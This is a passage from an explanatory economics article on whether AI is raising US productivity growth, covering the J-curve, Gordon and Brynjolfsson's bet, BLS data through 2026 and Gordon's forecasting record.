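Delay alone would only postpone the gains. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors add that a new technology can make productivity growth look slower than it is, because firms first make investments that the national accounts do not count as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. It takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganize the business around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million, or $90,000 per worker. If the reorganization is worth the $1 million it cost, the firm has still produced $10 million, but $1 million of it is an asset that nobody counts. The next year all 100 workers return to production and the reorganized firm makes $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, from $90,000 to $115,000 per worker, while the true gain is 15 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then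 climbs, roughly like a letter J.

For total factor productivity the paper gives the error as a formula:

measured growth − true growth = (c × growth of hidden capital) − (i × growth of hidden investment)

Here c is the income from uncounted capital and i is the value of new uncounted investment, both as shares of output. Early on, investment grows fast. If i is 2 percent and investment grows 30 percent a year, while c is 1 percent and the capital grows 20 percent, measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Later, investment levels off. If c has reached 4 percent and the capital still grows 5 percent a year, measured growth is 0.2 percentage points too high.

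AI investment of this kind explains little of the slowdown that began around 2005. The paper cites a Brookings Institution estimate that investment in self-driving vehicles topped $80 billion from 2014 to 2017, when consumers had bought almost none. By the paper's rough calculation, this investment lowered measured labor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points. Worldwide investment in private AI companies was only a little over $5 billion in 2016, when the slowdown was already more than ten years old. Large technology firms also spent money on AI, but it was still a small part of the economy.

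The J-curve is more useful for interpreting the years since ChatGPT, when far more firms have had a reason to reorganize. It also makes the optimists' case harder to refute, because weak productivity growth could mean that AI is disappointing or that firms are still investing in it. Telling these apart requires evidence on firms' spending on retraining and reorganization, which the accounts leave out.

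### From one job to the whole economy

By March 2025 Brynjolfsson saw the first signs that AI was raising productivity. He told the economist Paul Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), that companies using AI had measurable gains in call centers, software coding and sales. Some of the best evidence is his own 2023 study with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at one company. The company gave agents, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites an average gain of 14 percent. Novices resolved about a third more problems per hour, while the most experienced agents gained very little.

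A gain of this size in one job barely changes national productivity. About 2.2 million Americans worked in call centers in 2015, out of 122 million in private employment outside farming. If all of them became 14 percent more productive, call centers could handle the same calls with about 270,000 fewer people. Output per worker in the private economy would rise by 0.2 percent, or 0.02 percentage points a year over a decade.

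Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already estimated the effects of two more drastic changes. If AI replaced 60 percent of call-center workers, national labor productivity would rise by about 1 percent. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of professional drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, it would rise by 1.7 percent. Together, over ten years, these changes would add 0.27 points a year to productivity growth. The computer revival added about 1.2 points a year, so matching it would take more than four times as much change over the same period. That is possible for a technology that affects most office jobs, but results from a single job cannot establish that it will happen.

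### Better tools for science

Joel Mokyr objects that technology improves science as well as the reverse, an argument that does not depend on what computers do for offices. In the 2017 debate that Knowledge at Wharton transcribed, he described how 17th-century craftsmen built telescopes, microscopes, barometers and vacuum pumps. Scientists used these instruments to learn things that no craftsman had known, including that a vacuum is possible. Without that knowledge, nobody could have built a steam engine. Louis Pasteur likewise needed the better microscopes of the 1820s to discover that germs cause disease.

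Mokyr thinks scientists' tools are now improving far faster than before. Scientists have lasers, DNA sequencers and computers that can simulate physical processes. They can also search almost everything that other scientists have published, which matters if new ideas often come from combining old ones. He therefore expects discovery to speed up, which would make past growth a poor guide to future growth. Northwestern University's *Clash of the Titans* quotes him as calling genetic engineering "vastly bigger than communications". Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a related argument in a commencement speech in May 2013. He said the world had more trained researchers than before, they could share ideas more easily, and a global market offered larger rewards for success.

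Gordon replied that the tools were not new. Windows 95 was 22 years old by then and Wikipedia 16, and he said that many of their benefits had "already flowed into the discovery of new inventions". This answer works well for search engines, since productivity growth slowed while scientists had them, but less well for a tool that finds results nobody has published. Mokyr's argument also has a weakness, because he says that the past is a poor guide to the future but bases his optimism mainly on a pattern from the 17th century.

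AI has since become a tool of the kind he had in mind. By late 2026 it had proved major open results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it speeds up discovery in at least those fields. There is still little evidence that this raises output per hour. A proof raises it only when someone uses the proof to make something better or cheaper, which can take as long as with any other invention. Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still has to go through trials in patients.

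The figures Baily and colleagues collected in 2026 mostly measure activity. Their index of AI-related US patents has been about 50 percent higher since 2019 than before its rise began in 2018, but it counts inventions in AI rather than inventions made with AI's help. About 60 public companies a quarter mention AI in connection with research when they speak to investors. Scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of employment. None of these figures shows how much more research anyone gets for the same money. Gordon could now accept Mokyr's claim about discovery and still doubt that it will soon affect growth.

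### Free goods and GDP

The third objection is that growth never slowed as much as the statistics show. A free service adds almost nothing to GDP, however much people value it. At TED, Brynjolfsson estimated that the official figures left out more than $300 billion a year in free goods and services on the internet. Mokyr cites satellite navigation, which replaced paper maps, and streamed music.

Gordon, who served on the Boskin Commission, replies that the statistics have always missed such things. GDP did not include the benefit when cars rid the streets of horse manure, or when medicine and clean water removed the fear that a newborn had a one-in-four chance of dying within a year. Mokyr conceded the point about the past but thought the omissions were "much more noticeable today".

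The objection succeeds only if the statistics missed more growth after 2004 than before. If they missed half a percentage point a year in both periods, true growth would have fallen from 3.3 percent to 1.8 percent, and the slowdown would still be 1.5 points. To remove it, the missing growth would have to rise from half a point to two points a year. Brynjolfsson's $300 billion was about 2 percent of GDP at the time. Even if all of it had appeared within ten years, it would have added only about 0.2 points a year to growth.

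The two sides have moved closer on mismeasurement. The 2019 paper cited four studies, with different methods and data, that found it was not the main cause of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that he now considers it perhaps "not even the biggest part of the story" and puts more weight on reorganization. His group at Stanford has developed GDP-B, a measure of what goods are worth to the people who use them, and estimates that digital goods provide trillions of dollars of benefit. But nobody has a comparable figure for vaccines or sanitation a century ago, so a large benefit today does not show that GDP understates benefits by more than it did then.

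They may still disagree about what the figures are for. Gordon says social networks and games are outside GDP "for a good reason", because they do not help firms produce more or pay higher wages. This makes sense for a forecast of wages or tax revenue, but less so for the standard of living, the subject of his book, in which he gives great weight to benefits that GDP left out.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

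Economists who write about AI now often ask whether it resembles electricity. Paul David's 1990 comparison with electricity gave a reason for patience. Gordon also used electricity as a benchmark, asking whether a new technology changes as much as electricity did.

In their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues use the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to illustrate three ways a technology can affect productivity growth. The light bulb made work easier wherever people installed it, but once every workplace had one, productivity growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect because it kept improving and led firms to redesign their factories. The microscope made research itself more productive, which can raise growth for longer still. They credit the dynamo example to David and thank Gordon for conversations. In these terms, Gordon describes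 the computer as something like the light bulb, while Mokyr hopes for technologies that, like the microscope, make research more productive.

They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. In their 2026 article, they call the evidence "suggestive" and expect a noticeable rise in labor productivity, though its size and timing could vary widely. They cite a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

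One of their cautions comes close to Gordon's argument. Earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, already contribute to the recent trend in productivity, and their contribution may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to make up for that loss just to keep productivity growing at its current rate. AI could therefore qualify as a general-purpose technology and still leave productivity growing at about the rate Gordon predicted.

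## The bet with Brynjolfsson and Gordon's forecasting record

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have bet on whether US productivity growth will recover in the 2020s. They registered the wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to GiveWell charities. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he thinks of it as "more of a reputational bet".

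The blog post *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) gives three reasons why Brynjolfsson expected to win. First, new technologies, above all AI, were ready to raise productivity in many industries. Second, firms had already made many of the hidden investments of the J-curve, and the pandemic had pushed them into remote work and online services faster. Third, government spending and loose monetary policy would lower unemployment and raise wages, giving firms more reason to save labor. The third reason has little to do with AI, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had done little.

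Gordon answered that 1.8 percent did not fit the historical record. He pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, as McAfee (2026) recalls in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Other figures make the target look easier. In a paper for EIG (2026), a research group in Washington, Chad Syverson puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent. The official average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so Brynjolfsson could win the bet with growth below the postwar average.

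### The score after 27 quarters

The terms leave some doubt about whether growth is counted from the first quarter of 2020 or from the end of 2019, which would include growth during that first quarter. The end of 2019 is more consistent with Gordon's own practice. Gordon and Sayed (2024), in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, calculate growth for 2010–19 by averaging all forty quarterly rates, including the one for the first quarter of 2010. Applied to the bet, this method covers exactly ten years.

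In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that nonfarm business productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. The productivity index, set to 100 for 2017, was 120.0 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) on FRED, a Federal Reserve data site. At that growth rate, the index must have been about 104.9 at the end of 2019, and ten years of 1.8 percent growth from there would take it to 125.3.

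Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) that productivity then rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. It was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That puts the index at about 121.4, so growth has averaged about 2.2 percent a year so far. For Brynjolfsson to win, the index must rise another 3.2 percent over the remaining thirteen quarters, or about 1.0 percent a year. If the count starts from the first quarter of 2020, when productivity fell slightly, about 0.7 percent a year is enough.

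Gordon's book forecast that productivity in the whole economy, which usually grows more slowly than in business, would grow 1.2 percent a year to 2040. He will lose the bet if growth for the rest of the decade matches that forecast. To win, he needs another period like 2010–16, when business productivity grew 0.86 percent a year by his and Sayed's measure.

Data revisions could still change the standing of the bet. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters of 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. By August the average had fallen to 2.1. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from an initial 1.4 percent to 2.1 by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). A 0.1-point revision to the average so far changes the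 growth Brynjolfsson still needs by about 0.2 percentage points.

On August 5, 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Long Bets series*, gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. Only 14 people had contributed to that forecast, which predated the strong third quarter. It now looks somewhat low, though three years is long enough for a recession and a slow recovery.

### How much of the rise is AI

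In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the payoff from AI had begun. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent and wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". McAfee, who quotes the article, notes that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming to have won the bet.

2025 no longer stands out in the official figures. The BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.1 percent for 2025 and 3.0 percent for 2024. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, growth was 2.5 percent in 2025 and 2.3 percent in 2024. Brynjolfsson had made a similar announcement in 2021, when he and Georgios Petropoulos wrote that the 5.4 percent growth reported for the first quarter of that year was probably "not just a blip". By Gordon and Sayed's measure, productivity then fell 0.5 percent a year over 2021–22.

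A longer comparison is more informative. Combining the BLS index with its reported growth rates gives these averages for nonfarm business:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to end of 2023 | about 2.1 |
| End of 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | about 2.4 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came before 2024. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, and few firms could have reorganized around it so quickly. Generative AI therefore accounts for at most the later increase of about 0.3 points, which is small enough that it could be due to data revisions or the business cycle.

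Some of the optimists agree. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, told McAfee that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. Carollo and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve staff paper, also credit factors that predate generative AI. The remaining disagreement is over whether older forms of AI are an important part of those factors, which cannot be determined from national statistics.

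Total factor productivity (TFP) should be a better guide to innovation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has reported near-zero growth in utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes the effect of working existing people and machines harder. This suggests that more equipment and more intensive use of it account for much of the rise in output per hour. Gordon and Sayed's figures for 2020–23 also show a small contribution from TFP, only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 1.3 percent annual growth in business productivity.

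The TFP evidence slightly favors Gordon. The 1.3 percent that Gordon and Sayed reported in 2024 is well below the 2.1 percent in the latest official data for nearly the same sector and years. Their measure differs from the official one because it averages two estimates of national output, but later data revisions probably explain part of the gap and may have raised TFP too. The J-curve could also be lowering measured TFP.

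The industry figures fit AI as an explanation somewhat better. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, and in the third quarter of 2026 it grew at a rate of 0.3 percent while productivity in all nonfarm business grew at 3.6 percent. In 2000 Gordon found nearly the opposite pattern, with no improvement outside durable manufacturing. AI in offices would concentrate gains outside factories, but so would working from home, which Gordon expected in 2021 to raise productivity.

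### Layoffs and rehiring

According to an automated summary of a Bloomberg segment from May 2026, Gordon attributes much of the recent rise to layoffs. He and Sayed had already developed a theory of how layoffs affect productivity. Because productivity growth is output growth minus hours growth, it depends on how quickly firms adjust hours when output changes.

When demand changes, firms adjust their hours slowly because hiring and firing are expensive. In 1950–85, when output grew 1 percent more than its trend, hours rose 0.46 percent in the same quarter and another 0.26 percent over the next four. Output per hour therefore rose 0.54 percent and then fell 0.26 percent as hiring caught up, without any new invention.

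In a normal recession, the same delay makes productivity fall because output drops faster than hours. In 2009, firms panicked after Lehman Brothers collapsed and cut hours by more than output fell. Gordon and Sayed estimate that hours fell about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent that output fell below its trend. They call the additional cuts "excess layoffs". Productivity rose 6.6 percent that year, with the biggest gains in manufacturing, construction and finance.

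Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 machines a week. Orders fall by 5 percent, but the firm expects worse and lays off ten people. The other 90 make 95 machines, so output per worker rises 5.6 percent. When orders return, the firm hires ten people back and output per worker falls to its old level. If the rehiring takes ten years, it lowers productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year.

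Gordon and Sayed think this happened to the whole economy in the 2010s. They assume that the rehiring lasted from mid-2009 to mid-2019 and faded steadily. They calculate that without the layoffs and rehiring, productivity would have grown 1.9 percent a year in 2010–19 instead of 1.1 percent, and they conclude that concern about "secular stagnation" has been overstated.

To test the model, they estimated it on data through 2016 and used it to predict the next three years. It predicted growth of 1.75 percent a year for 2017–19, close to the actual 1.84 and about double the rate of 2010–16. Most of the predicted improvement came from the end of rehiring. This is good evidence for their account, but the test was not fully independent because they had chosen the ten-year pattern of rehiring after comparing seven versions of the model on data that ran through 2019.

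The theory also fits the pandemic. Productivity grew 5.6 percent in 2020 as firms cut hours, then declined as they rehired. Shutdowns caused part of the 2020 jump by shrinking low-productivity services the most, which raised the average.

Layoffs are a less plausible explanation for the years since 2023. In 2009 and 2020, output fell and hours fell further. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, firms hired few people, but total hours still rose 0.2 percent while output rose 2.5 percent. Marketplace, in *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), even suggested that a lack of hiring might be holding productivity back. In Gordon and Sayed's model, firms finish adjusting their hours to a change in output within five quarters, so slow hiring after a single burst of demand cannot explain productivity growth that has averaged about 2.4 percent for almost three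 years.

Their model provides a better explanation, but it helps Gordon's side of the bet less. Once firms had finished rehiring after the pandemic, productivity growth should have returned to its underlying rate. If that rate is about 1.9 percent, most of the growth since 2023 is simply normal growth, and Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributes nothing.

Gordon and Sayed's 1.9 is not exactly comparable to the bet's 1.8, because it covers private business including farms and leaves out the recession of 2008–09. In their model, excess layoffs and rehiring cancel out over the whole cycle, so an average that includes both needs little correction. The official average from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 was 1.5 percent, below the bet's threshold. The underlying rate before the pandemic was probably between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, depending on how much weight one gives a severe recession.

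Even so, the paper weakens Gordon's case for pessimism. In 2018 he attributed the slow growth of 2006–16 mainly to the maturity of the digital revolution. By 2024 he attributed much of the slow growth of the 2010s to rehiring, which ended before the pandemic. The two explanations cannot both fully account for the same missing growth. The weaker claim that growth has slowed since the great inventions still holds. Even 1.9 percent is below the 2.4 percent average for 1950–2009, and far below the 3.3 percent of 1996–2004. The estimated trend in TFP was also still falling, to 0.18 percent a year in 2017–19.

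### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2000 Gordon doubted the New Economy, though he gave no number for future growth. Productivity then grew fast for about four more years. He revised his view in 2003 in a Brookings Institution paper titled "Exploding Productivity Growth". He later attributed the explosion of 2001–04 to a mixture of "savage corporate cost cutting" and delayed learning from the internet, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Real Negative Real Shock* (2011). His doubts in 2000 were therefore wrong about the next few years but right about the decade after 2004.

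Gordon made his first forecast that is easy to score in 2010, in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*. He looked for precedents in the previous 7, 20 and 116 years, and predicted that from 2007 to 2027 productivity would grow 2.05 percent a year in private nonfarm business and 1.7 percent a year in the whole economy. His forecast for private nonfarm business was higher than the rate he later bet against.

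The table's outcomes for the whole economy are rough estimates. Each is the official figure for nonfarm business minus 0.35 points, the difference between Gordon's two 2010 forecasts.

| Forecast | Percent a year | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Output per hour, nonfarm business** | | |
| 2010, for 2007–27 | 2.05 | about 1.7; almost certainly too high |
| Bet, for 2020–29 | 1.8 or less | about 2.2; not yet due |
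| **Output per hour, whole economy** | | |
| 2010, for 2007–27 | 1.7 | about 1.4; probably too high |
| 2014, for the decades after 2007 | 1.3 | about 1.4; not yet due |
| 2016, to 2040 | 1.2 | about 1.8 since 2017; not yet due |
| **Output per person** | | |
| 2014, for the decades after 2007 | 0.9 | not yet due |
| **Income or consumption per person** | | |
| 2012, consumption of the bottom 99 percent | 0.2 | not yet due |
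| 2014, disposable income of the bottom 99 percent | 0.2 | not yet due |
| 2016, disposable income of the median person | 0.3 | not yet due |

Gordon's 2010 forecast was too optimistic. Nonfarm business productivity would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year until the end of 2027 to reach it. His 2014 forecast has done well so far, while the 2016 one looks too low, though it has 14 years left. He seems to have followed recent history too closely. In 2010 his 20-year precedent included the computer revival, and in 2016, after several very slow years, he left the revival out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later criticized this way of forecasting.

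Gordon's income forecasts depend mostly on the headwinds, so they should be judged separately. In his 2012 paper, he said that consumption growth could stay below 0.5 percent a year for "an extended period of decades", as The World reported in *US economy and future growth well depressing* (2016). Nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time. Faster productivity growth would not by itself prove Gordon wrong about incomes. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1 percent. Workers' share of nonfarm business output was 52.9 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.
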